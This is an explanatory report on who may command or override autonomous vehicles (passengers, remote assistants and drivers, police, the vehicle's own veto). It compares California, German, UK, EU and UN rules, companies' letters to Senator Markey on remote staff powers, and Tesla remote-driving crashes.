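# Who May Command or Override an Autonomous Vehicle: Passengers, Remote Operators, Police and the Vehicle Itself

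## Who gives orders to an autonomous vehicle and what kinds of order there are

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for all or part of a trip, with nobody aboard steering, braking or watching the road. The most familiar are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around a city with the driver's seat empty. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Other companies run driverless trucks and shuttles.

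The driver of an ordinary car listens to passengers, obeys police officers and ignores strangers shouting from the pavement, without needing a written ranking. A driverless car gets the same kinds of instructions, as well as new ones from company staff over a data link. Someone has to decide in advance which instructions the vehicle will carry out, and from whom. Authority here means the right to have a given kind of instruction carried out, within stated limits.

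### What the vehicle does on its own

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which the engineering society SAE International wrote jointly with ISO, the international standards body. California's vehicle regulator cites the 2021 edition in its rules. J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements.

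An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. That task is the real-time work of driving. It covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination or when to travel, so a vehicle can do all of its own driving and still take its destination from somebody else. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because in law it suggests self-government, and even the most advanced ADS obeys its users' commands.

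SAE International's J3016 standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives with some help. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system drives only under defined conditions, such as in one city or in fair weather, and handles its own failures within them. Level 5 has no such limits. A newer edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 4 more plainly as automated driving with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Robotaxis are Level 4, and it is harder to settle who commands them because nobody on board has the job of driver.

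When a trip cannot or should not go on, a Level 4 vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Pulling on to the shoulder qualifies, but despite the name, stopping in its current lane may too, depending on what has failed and what is around the vehicle.

Under J3016's 2021 definitions, a user's request to stop is already met more readily than a request to drive. The ADS moves to a minimal risk condition after a serious failure, when it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions, or when a user requests it. If a user asks to take over the driving, however, the ADS may delay the handover, for instance until the car has come out of a tight curve or left a close-packed convoy.

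### Where, which manoeuvre, how hard to brake

SAE International divides driving decisions into three levels, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Strategic decisions concern whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake, when to change lane and what speed suits the street. Operational decisions are the split-second steering and braking corrections that keep a car in its lane or clear of a sudden obstacle. The dynamic driving task includes tactical and operational decisions but not strategic ones.

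The division is a good first guide to who might sensibly command what. A passenger can change the destination without knowing anything about the traffic, but a spoken order to brake usually comes too late.

The boundaries between these kinds of order are not always clear. Under J3016, a remote assistant may give a vehicle "revised goals" but may not choose its destination. "Wait beyond the next junction" looks like a revised goal and "go to the other station" looks like a destination, but a company has to decide how to classify the orders in between. Ride-hailing fleets also automate some strategic decisions, using software to pick the route and sometimes the next destination according to purposes the company has set.

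### The parties

SAE International defines a passenger as a user in the vehicle who has no role in operating it. Whether someone is a passenger can change during a trip and has little to do with where they sit. A person behind the wheel of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature is a passenger while the feature is on and becomes the driver again at the exit. Passengers normally choose the destination, and the definition of a passenger in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows this.

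The owner may be elsewhere. In one of SAE International's examples, an owner sends a Level 5 car to the airport to collect several family members and bring them home. Everyone aboard is a passenger, and the owner is the dispatcher, the person who puts the vehicle into service. The definitions do not settle whether the owner's or the family's wish takes priority if the family would rather stop for dinner.

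The fleet company usually dispatches its robotaxis. It checks that each vehicle is fit for the road, engages the automated driving system (ADS), authorises trips, arranges help, and deals with the police. A passenger who taps "start ride" is requesting a trip from a system the company has already switched on.

The term "remote operator" covers company staff who do either of two different jobs from a distance. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or revised goals when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS continues to do all the driving. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time and may overrule the ADS on steering and speed. A remote driver need not be far from the vehicle, since SAE International counts a person parking a car with a key fob as one, even if that person is sitting in the back seat.

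The terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" entered J3016 only in 2021. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the interviewer thought such work was "a bit over the horizon". Five years later, all seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned were using remote staff. Most said their staff only assisted the vehicle, but Tesla's could also drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

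Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 vehicles, so they cannot watch every car. They answer requests from the ADS. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a specialist team in the United States that handles collisions, police and towing.

Emergency officials are police officers, firefighters, medics and emergency dispatchers acting in that role. They can give orders to the vehicle in the street, by voice or gesture, or through the company. In California, for example, they can send the company a message naming an area that it must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid. Bystanders are the other people outside the car, such as a pedestrian or a motorist flashing headlamps. A road worker holding a stop sign does not fit clearly into either group.

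J3016 discusses a police officer using a loudspeaker and a motorist flashing headlamps in the same note. Both create conditions that the automated driving system (ADS) senses, and neither becomes a remote driver as a result. This is a sound description of the engineering, but it doesn't establish which of them the car should obey.

The ADS is also a party because it can hold a veto, the power to reject or delay an instruction that it judges unsafe. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a remote assistant's suggestion only when the ADS finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility's reply to Markey described an ADS that can reject, adjust or delay what staff suggest. A vehicle may also stop with no instruction from anyone aboard. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that a Waymo car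 in San Francisco pulled itself over in September 2026 after detecting what the company called a violation.

### What an instruction does

"Command" covers several acts that leave the ADS with very different amounts of choice. The examples below are typical, but a company could set the last column differently.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What the ADS still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a fact | "That object is an empty bag" | Whether and how to proceed |
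| Approve a plan | Yes to a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed | When to begin, and whether the plan is still safe |
| Propose a path | A line around some roadworks | Whether to take the path, and all steering and speed |
| Change the goal | A new destination or stopping place | The manoeuvres, and often the route |
| Stop the vehicle | A passenger pulls an emergency lever | Where to stop and how sharply |
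| Take direct control | A remote driver steers and brakes | Little or nothing |
| Forbid movement | A firefighter holds the car beside a hose | Nothing, until somebody lifts the ban |

Even supplying a fact can decide what a vehicle does, so the instructions do not simply get stronger further down the table. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

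The ADS can check a proposed path against its own sensors, but it can hardly check an answer about the bag that way, since it requested help because its sensors couldn't settle the question. Its veto is therefore weakest against a wrong answer to its own request for information. Federal investigators found a similar case in Austin, where a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

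Changing the goal is nearly the opposite case, because a new destination may take a passenger across the city without changing any decision about braking or lane position. Taking direct control is clearly an override, because the remote driver's decisions replace those of the ADS on the tasks it was built to handle.

Orders to slow down, stop or stay put are protective orders, meaning that they are meant to reduce danger. An order to stop is complete once the car is still, but an order to stay put remains in force, so somebody must have the authority to lift it. Companies limit who has that authority. Waymo, for example, said in February 2026 that only its specialist response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

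### One trip to the station

Suppose a woman books a robotaxi from her flat to a railway station, on a service with fairly ordinary rules. She has the authority to choose the destination, which is a strategic decision. The company has already decided that the car is fit for service, and its software picks the route.

Two streets on, the car stops for a dark shape in the road. The passenger can see that it is a bin bag and says so, but the car stays where it is because this company's automated driving system does not accept facts about the road from passengers. It sends a request to a remote assistant several hundred miles away, who looks at the camera images and reports an empty bag, and the car moves off. The passenger had the better view but no authority to tell the car what the object was. She could have changed the destination to the airport, which the remote assistant could not do in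 that role.

A remote assistant may propose a path but cannot force the automated driving system (ADS) to take it. For example, the assistant might propose a path through a gap at roadworks while a cyclist is in the gap. The ADS rejects the path, then takes it ten seconds later when the gap is clear.

Near the station, a police officer has closed the street and waves the car away. The officer may bar the passenger, the company and the assistant from using that street, but has no authority to choose a different station for the passenger. She decides to walk and presses the button that asks the car to pull over. The car crosses the junction before stopping, because she has authority over whether it stops but the ADS has some control over where.

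After she gets out, a firefighter runs a hose in front of the wheels and tells the car to stay put. An hour earlier, the company's dispatching software could send the car anywhere in the city. Now it should not be able to move the car at all, even though another customer is waiting.

A different party was in charge of that car at each stop, and at some stops two were. A workable rule has to name both the party and the kind of instruction, and usually the circumstances.

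### Ability, right and responsibility

A pedestrian can make a robotaxi stop by stepping in front of it. This ability to command the car comes from how it works, and gives the pedestrian no right to hold it there. The police officer at the closed street still has the right to redirect traffic if the ADS fails to recognise the gesture, but the car drives on. Companies decide which abilities to build into their equipment. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks do not permit remote driving at all, so giving an assistant more authority would not enable them to steer one. Rights come from laws, contracts and company rules, which can change quickly without any change to the vehicle.

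Responsibility for the outcome is separate from the other two, but people often confuse them by asking who had "control", a word that SAE International strongly discourages because its technical, legal and everyday meanings differ. Waymo's phrase "advice, not control" describes ability, meaning that its remote assistants do not steer or brake. The safety engineer Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, insists that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Even if Waymo is right about the steering, Koopman can be right that the combination needs judging, because an assistant who never brakes can still supply the information that sends a car past a school bus.

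The technical use of "responsible" can mislead. Interiano described industry guidance under which the automated driving system (ADS) is responsible for "the behavior and maneuver" when a remote assistant helps. This assigns a task to equipment, which cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. In California, when a police officer alleges that a car broke a traffic law while the ADS was driving, the notice goes to the manufacturer, regardless of who gave the instruction the car was following.

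## Which person the law puts in charge

California's notice goes to the manufacturer. Under the state's definitions, a car that is driving itself has no driver to receive it. Other governments assign the driver's legal role differently. Before a company decides who may give its vehicles which instructions, it needs to check four things in the law of each place where they run: who counts as the driver, what remote staff may do, what a passenger may do, and whether the vehicle may or must reject an instruction.

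California has some of the most detailed rules on who is in charge. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive in the country. Article 3.7 covers testing, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements for remote staff to commercial service.

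### Who counts as the driver

The California DMV defines a driver as the natural person who "drives or is in actual physical control" of the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode. A vehicle is in autonomous mode while its automated driving system (ADS) performs the dynamic driving task, so a robotaxi on an ordinary trip has no driver under this definition.

A remote driver fits these definitions badly. The alternative to autonomous mode is "conventional mode", which requires a driver in the driver's seat. When a remote driver does all of the driving, the ADS has stopped performing the task, so that person seems to be the driver legally. It is less clear who the driver is when a remote driver only brakes and the ADS keeps steering. This could matter after a traffic violation, because an officer who writes a notice of noncompliance must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged.

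In 2017, the Texas legislature made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator for the purpose of traffic law. This gives the police someone to cite, though the operator may be a company with nobody near the car.

Germany replaced the driver of a driverless vehicle with a technical supervisor, a new role that the advisory firm Rödl & Partner described while the change was still a draft. The supervisor might work from a control centre and does not have to watch the whole trip. The government's 2021 bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service, at first within defined operating areas.

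The technical supervisor must be a natural person. Germany's digital industry wants companies to be eligible too. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) proposes letting an organisation hold the post and divide its tasks among staff. That would suit a large fleet, but it would make it harder to find out who approved a particular manoeuvre unless the company kept good records.

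Germany has a separate ordinance for remote driving, in force since 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. Under it, the person at the remote controls is the driver and has a driver's duties.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's job. A car that needs somebody aboard has a user-in-charge, who sits where they could take control but is not driving. While the system drives, the user-in-charge commits no offence through how the car drives, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. The company that obtained approval for the system, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for its driving. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on the trip. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

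International rules allow all of these answers. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since July 2022 an ADS that complies with national law has satisfied this requirement. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical conditions for approving fully driverless vehicles, while each member state's traffic law determines who the driver is. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems, mainly for motorways, and requires a driver in the seat. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles advanced a broader draft regulation that also covers vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat.

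### What remote staff may do

California's definitions of remote driver and remote assistant match those in J3016. An assistant may offer "information or advice" and "revised goals and/or tasks", and may alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The California DMV replaced its first draft's definitions with J3016's after companies objected that the draft did not match industry standards, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

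Section 227.38 of the rules treats a remote driver much like a driver behind the wheel. The company must identify each remote driver to the department, which issues an individual permit. An applicant needs three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, no fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must also describe how it will prevent fatigue, and remote drivers of heavy trucks must obey limits on working hours and join a drug-testing programme.

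Section 227.40 requires much less of a remote assistant. An assistant needs a valid driving licence but not an individual permit or a clean driving record, and the company does not have to assess fatigue. Training is similar for both jobs. Staff first complete foundational training and assessments, then qualify separately for each type of request or driving task, and the company keeps a current list of who may do what. For example, an assistant qualified only for questions about roadworks should not receive a request about a school bus.

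The section does not specify which country must have issued the licence or where the assistant must work. Both omissions matter to Waymo, because Senator Markey's office (2026) found that it was the only one of seven companies with remote assistants overseas and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lacked a US licence. There is also no maximum number of vehicles per assistant, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available. The rules do not limit the delay on a company's data link, but the company must state the average and maximum delay in its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk.

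The school bus case in Austin, where the assistant's error was in the information supplied, is evidence that steering is not the only dangerous part of remote work. That weakens the case for regulating assistants less strictly. A company could follow section 227.40 exactly and still put a tired person with a poor driving record in a position to make the same mistake.

California also gives remote assistants more direct power than the word "advice" implies. Every assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there, with the ADS performing no functions. Article 3.8 also mentions an option in which the assistant requests a minimal risk condition and the ADS carries it out. Stopping in the travel path could leave the car in a traffic lane, whereas requesting a minimal risk condition gives the ADS a chance to reach the kerb. A designer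 should provide both options and make them easy for the assistant to tell apart.

The rules for heavy trucks also limit the reasons for an order. When an emergency or roadworks closes a truck's approved route and nobody is aboard to drive, the remote assistant or remote driver must follow directions from first responders and traffic-control staff. The assistant or driver may send the truck along an alternative route only if it needs to keep moving for safety, not because a delivery is late. They also may not rely solely on an ordinary mapping application, which might take the truck under a bridge that is too low.

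These requirements may soon be only a minimum, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed another California law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It requires stronger operator support from 2028, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported, and lets local authorities penalise companies whose vehicles obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the bill, which had requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers, "local incident technicians" and manual override systems. A company planning its staffing for 2028 should work from the signed text, since the bill may have changed a good deal after that analysis.

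German law lets the technical supervisor approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed, prescribe a different one, or deactivate the vehicle. The vehicle plans and carries out all steering itself, as Rödl & Partner noted. Anyone who wants to steer remotely must instead qualify under the remote-driving ordinance. A separate ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets out further duties for the supervisor, the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper, who is usually its owner.

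EU Regulation 2022/1426 similarly allows a "remote intervention operator" to help a driverless vehicle from outside when it is safe to do so, but not to drive it. The automated driving system must keep performing the dynamic driving task.

Under Britain's 2024 Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no one is controlling its motion or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore could not win approval for a weak system by having an employee watch the video constantly, ready to brake. It could still have staff who respond to the vehicle's requests for guidance, as most robotaxi companies do.

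The EU has a stricter rule for robots that work off the road. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery such as warehouse robots. If such a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do these things only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

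A robotaxi company could not simply copy the last requirement, because a car that halts when its supervisor's link fails may block a junction, whereas a warehouse robot blocks an aisle. The short list of commands is easier to adopt, and it resembles the German list.

### What a passenger may do

The California DMV defines a passenger as an occupant with "no role in the operation of that vehicle" while the autonomous technology is engaged. A passenger may summon the vehicle and choose a destination, but does not switch on the technology or monitor the vehicle.

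The definition does not address a passenger's ability to stop the car. Article 3.8 requires a two-way link between passengers and remote staff for failures and other dangerous conditions, but it does not require a stop button. A passenger who feels unwell and wants to get out depends on the controls the company has chosen to fit, or on reaching somebody over the link. The definition does not prevent a company from fitting a stop button, since asking a car to pull over is not the same as operating it.

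European rules give passengers more control. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires that occupants have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. The German Road Traffic Act goes further and requires that either the occupants or the technical supervisor be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. When deactivated, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, so it still partly determines where it stops.

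The UK's Act does not give passengers a general power to stop the vehicle. The government can add one through the conditions for approving vehicles or licensing operators, so a designer of a British service needs to check those conditions as well as the Act. The approved system may ask a user-in-charge, unlike a passenger, to take over, and after a set period that person becomes responsible for the driving again.

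### When the vehicle may or must refuse

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act contains the clearest duty to refuse a command. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the technical supervisor prescribes. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, whether or not they are taking part in traffic, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition instead of carrying it out.

A German driverless vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre prescribed by its technical supervisor if the manoeuvre would endanger people, but not merely because it would break a traffic rule. Suppose a broken-down delivery van blocks a narrow street, and the only way past is across a line that vehicles may not cross. The driverless vehicle cannot continue without breaking traffic law, so it must stop by itself, propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor, and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may then let it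 cross the line if the road is clear. If the supervisor instead prescribes a path into the way of an oncoming cyclist, the vehicle must refuse.

California has no matching procedure. A manufacturer must certify that its ADS is designed to follow traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Getting past a van to save five minutes is not obviously a safety reason, and the rules on remote assistants do not let them excuse a violation. A company that wants assistants to approve such manoeuvres needs legal advice on each kind before it gives them an approval button.

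The California rules require the vehicle not to follow some instructions from passengers and owners. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive autonomously outside their approved operating conditions. The car must therefore not drive itself to an address beyond the service area, even if a passenger asks it to. If somebody buys or leases an autonomous car, the manufacturer must not let its automated driving system operate on public roads until the car has any safety or legal update that the manufacturer has released.

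Vehicles must also meet industry standards for detecting and resisting "false vehicle control commands". This protects against an outsider posing as a remote assistant, but not against a genuine assistant who gives a bad order, and the California articles contain no express duty to check for bad orders. All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. German law would require a system to ignore a prescribed manoeuvre that was dangerous. In California, the public must rely mostly on the companies' word and any evidence in their safety cases.

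Even the German duty applies only to manoeuvres, so it offers little protection when a supervisor gives the vehicle incorrect information, as the assistant in Austin did.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a driver can normally take over from a Level 3 system by steering, braking or accelerating. But if the system detects that the driver's action is about to cause a collision, the regulation allows, but does not require, the system to reduce or suppress the effect of that action. The exception is narrow, but it shows that regulators will accept a system overriding even a licensed driver who is at the controls.

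### What may change in the United States

Federal law leaves most of these questions to the states. The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have licensed and policed drivers, and an ADS does not fit neatly into either category. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Google that, for its proposed car, it would interpret "driver" in federal equipment standards to mean the self-driving system. This interpretation helped settle which equipment rules the car had to meet, but it did not give anyone the authority to direct the car.

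The main bill on autonomous cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026. It would override state autonomous vehicle laws and allow vehicles without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

The bill's effect on California's staffing rules would depend on its final wording. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quoted a version under which no state could enforce a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture or sale of autonomous vehicles by a manufacturer with a safety case. A training requirement for remote assistants does not prohibit a sale, but a manufacturer might argue that it does so "in part" if the state withholds a permit because staff have not met it.

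By June the bill had not become part of the larger transport package. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had passed a Motor Vehicle Modernization Act with no major provisions on autonomous vehicles. Another committee's BUILD America 250 Act did include such provisions, with a focus on commercial vehicles such as trucks.

That Act would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers of driverless vehicles to be physically in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Because the Act focuses on commercial vehicles, Waymo could probably keep its robotaxi assistants in the Philippines even if Congress passed it.

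Senator Markey wants wider rules, and when he published his findings on 31 March 2026, his office promised a bill on where remote operators work, what qualifications they need, how much delay their data links may have, and what companies must report. Senator Markey's office (2026) had already announced a separate bill in January, the AV Safety Data Act, on reporting miles, unplanned stops and injuries.

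Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was also developing federal safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. The same month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards on keeping autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Until some of this becomes law, an American company needs a separate set of permissions for each state, and its software has to apply the right set when a truck crosses a state line.

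### The four questions by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction or rule | Who is the driver? | What may remote staff do? | What may a passenger do? | May or must the vehicle refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody while the ADS drives; unclear when a remote driver shares the task | Assistants advise, revise goals and stop the vehicle; remote drivers with permits may drive | Summon the vehicle, enter a destination and talk to staff | Must not drive itself outside approved conditions; must resist false commands; no express duty to check an assistant's order |
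| Germany | Nobody aboard a driverless vehicle; a remote driver counts as the driver | Supervisors approve or prescribe manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle | Deactivate the vehicle, which then stops itself | Must refuse a prescribed manoeuvre that would endanger people |
| United Kingdom | A user-in-charge is not liable for the system's driving; a robotaxi has a licensed operator | Oversee the trip and respond to problems | The Act gives no general power to stop the vehicle | The Act has no express rule on refusing instructions |
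| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National law decides | Intervene where safe, but not drive | Request a stop | Remote intervention only where safe |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3) | The person in the driver's seat, who must be ready to take over | No role | No role; the driver may take over | May suppress a driver's action that is about to cause a collision |
| US federal law | Mostly left to the states | No general rule for robotaxis; a pending bill would keep staff for driverless commercial vehicles in the country | Mostly left to the states | No general rule; federal requirements on driving behaviour are in development |
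| EU Machinery Regulation (off-road robots) | No driver; a supervisor where relevant | Start, stop or move the machine to safety | Not applicable | Must not operate if a required supervisory function is inactive |

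## Deciding what a remote operator may do

The law leaves companies a good deal of choice about what a remote operator may do. California, for example, permits both remote assistance and remote driving, but a company need not employ remote drivers. The possible powers, ordered roughly by how much work the person takes over from the automated driving system (ADS), are to answer a question, approve a plan, draw a path, change the destination, order a stop, nudge the vehicle and drive it. Powers later in this list are not always more dangerous, since a wrong answer about a traffic light can do far more harm than a change of destination.

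*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes choosing between assistance and driving based mainly on the situations in which a vehicle will need help and what its ADS can already do there, and less on the effort of development and integration. A company that follows this approach can list the places where its cars get stuck, find the lowest level of remote intervention that frees them, and require a separate reason for each higher level.

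The American industry issued its own guidance in 2023 through a group of companies called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) keeps J3016's definition of remote assistance and sets out a process in which the vehicle collects data, an event triggers a request, and the assistant responds. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains that the best practice treats remote driving, remote monitoring, customer support and dispatching (choosing destinations and start times) as different jobs, even when one person does several of them. The best practice is voluntary, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to cite it in guidance for the UN's regulation on automated driving.

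### What seven companies allow

In February and March 2026, seven American companies described their staff's powers in letters to Senator Markey. The table ranks the companies roughly from least staff power to most.

| Company | Highest power it described | Other powers it described | Who starts the contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | None | The truck |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None | The vehicle |
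| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice outside pre-approved behaviour | None | Unclear: the vehicle proposes choices, but staff also start sessions |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | Assess the scene | The vehicle |
| Motional | Direct the vehicle to move or stop | Approve a plan, suggest a path | Usually the vehicle |
| Waymo | Prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Answer questions, suggest paths | The vehicle |
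| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Advise, nudge, change the path or destination, lock and unlock doors, reboot systems | The vehicle or a rider |

Aurora and Nuro may rank low in the table partly because they gave so little detail. "Advice" could cover anything from naming an object to drawing a route around it. Zoox is unusual in having express federal permission for its remote guidance. The conditions of its exemption from some vehicle standards allow the guidance and set training and reporting requirements.

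### From an answer to a stop

Answering the vehicle's questions is the easiest power to grant. The simplest tasks in Waymo's letter are checking whether a car is occupied or clean. An exchange takes seconds. Because the vehicle's veto is least effective against a wrong answer, a company should sort questions by the harm a mistake would cause. A mistake about whether the cabin is clean gives the next passenger an unpleasant ride, but somebody may die if an assistant wrongly reports that a light is green. For a question like that, the car might reasonably wait for a better view or a second opinion.

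Approving a plan suits cases where the ADS has worked out a manoeuvre that would depart from its usual rules. In an example from the AVSC best practice, a road crew has sprayed temporary lane lines that lead on to the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS plans to follow the lines and requests confirmation. The assistant looks at the images, judges that this is a fair exception and approves the plan, and the car goes round the roadworks.

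May Mobility's staff can approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Such an approval is more than advice because it lifts a limit that engineers set for a reason, so it should cover only one manoeuvre in one place for a short time. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands. If the expiry time is short enough, that would stop an approval from taking effect after the scene has changed.

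Drawing a path helps when the ADS has no plan or a poor one. Motional's staff might propose two consecutive lane changes to get a car past a blocked pick-up area, instead of letting it wait for the traffic to clear. The vehicle's veto works best here, but its sensors may miss fresh concrete or a strip of police tape across an otherwise clear street. The remote assistant needs to check for these hazards, so the screen should give a wide enough view.

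Changing the destination adds little physical danger, but it can take a passenger somewhere they did not choose. The AVSC's scheme classes it as dispatching, but Tesla lets the same staff who answer the car's requests for help do it. A change is sometimes justified, for example when the police have closed the street outside the passenger's hotel. Except in an emergency, the assistant should get the passenger's agreement first.

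An order to stop can protect people from something the car cannot sense, such as a gas leak two streets ahead. Motional was the only company to describe such an order in its letter. At an emergency scene or in unusual road conditions, its staff may direct a vehicle to move or to stop safely while they assess the situation. California's April rules, which came after the letters, require a stop command. Stopping a car in a live lane is risky, but that seems a reason to train people to use the command rather than to withhold it.

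### Moving a stuck car

A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, and a tow truck may be half an hour away. Waymo and Tesla have both built tools for this situation, with very different limits.

Waymo's tool is for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of its US response team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo has evidently not needed it to run its service, but the first person to use it on a real motorway will have no experience with it beyond training.

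Tesla's staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards over a short distance at low speed and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph if the ADS grants access. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a stricter condition, that direct control can start only from a standstill. The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands. Tesla says it gives staff this power so that they can promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency crews or a field worker.

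A nudge differs from driving in control as well as speed. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman defines an operator as someone who performs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering to stay on the road. Waymo's worker chooses when the car moves but does not steer it along the way. Speed also matters because a car at 10 mph has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph. Even 2 mph is too fast if somebody is lying against a wheel, so after a collision, the space around and under the car needs to be checked before a nudge.

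Tesla is the only one of the seven with a record of remote driving to examine, and it is not encouraging. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, so a remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a remote driver took over a stopped car in Austin and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a remote operator was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

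Both Austin cars crashed with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both impacts were within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey, so such a cap makes crashes milder but does not stop remote drivers from crashing.

Electrek counted 22 crash reports that Tesla had filed for its ADS. A remote operator was moving the car in about one in seven of them, a high share for something Tesla calls a last resort. The comparison is rough, because remote operators take over only in places the ADS has already failed to handle, and other drivers were at fault in many of the remaining crashes. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company does not publish how often its staff take control.

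Aurora objects to remote driving for a different reason. Interiano wrote that because Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, outsiders cannot use those controls either. A company that builds a remote steering function has to defend it against attackers for as long as the vehicle is on the road, even if its own staff rarely use it.

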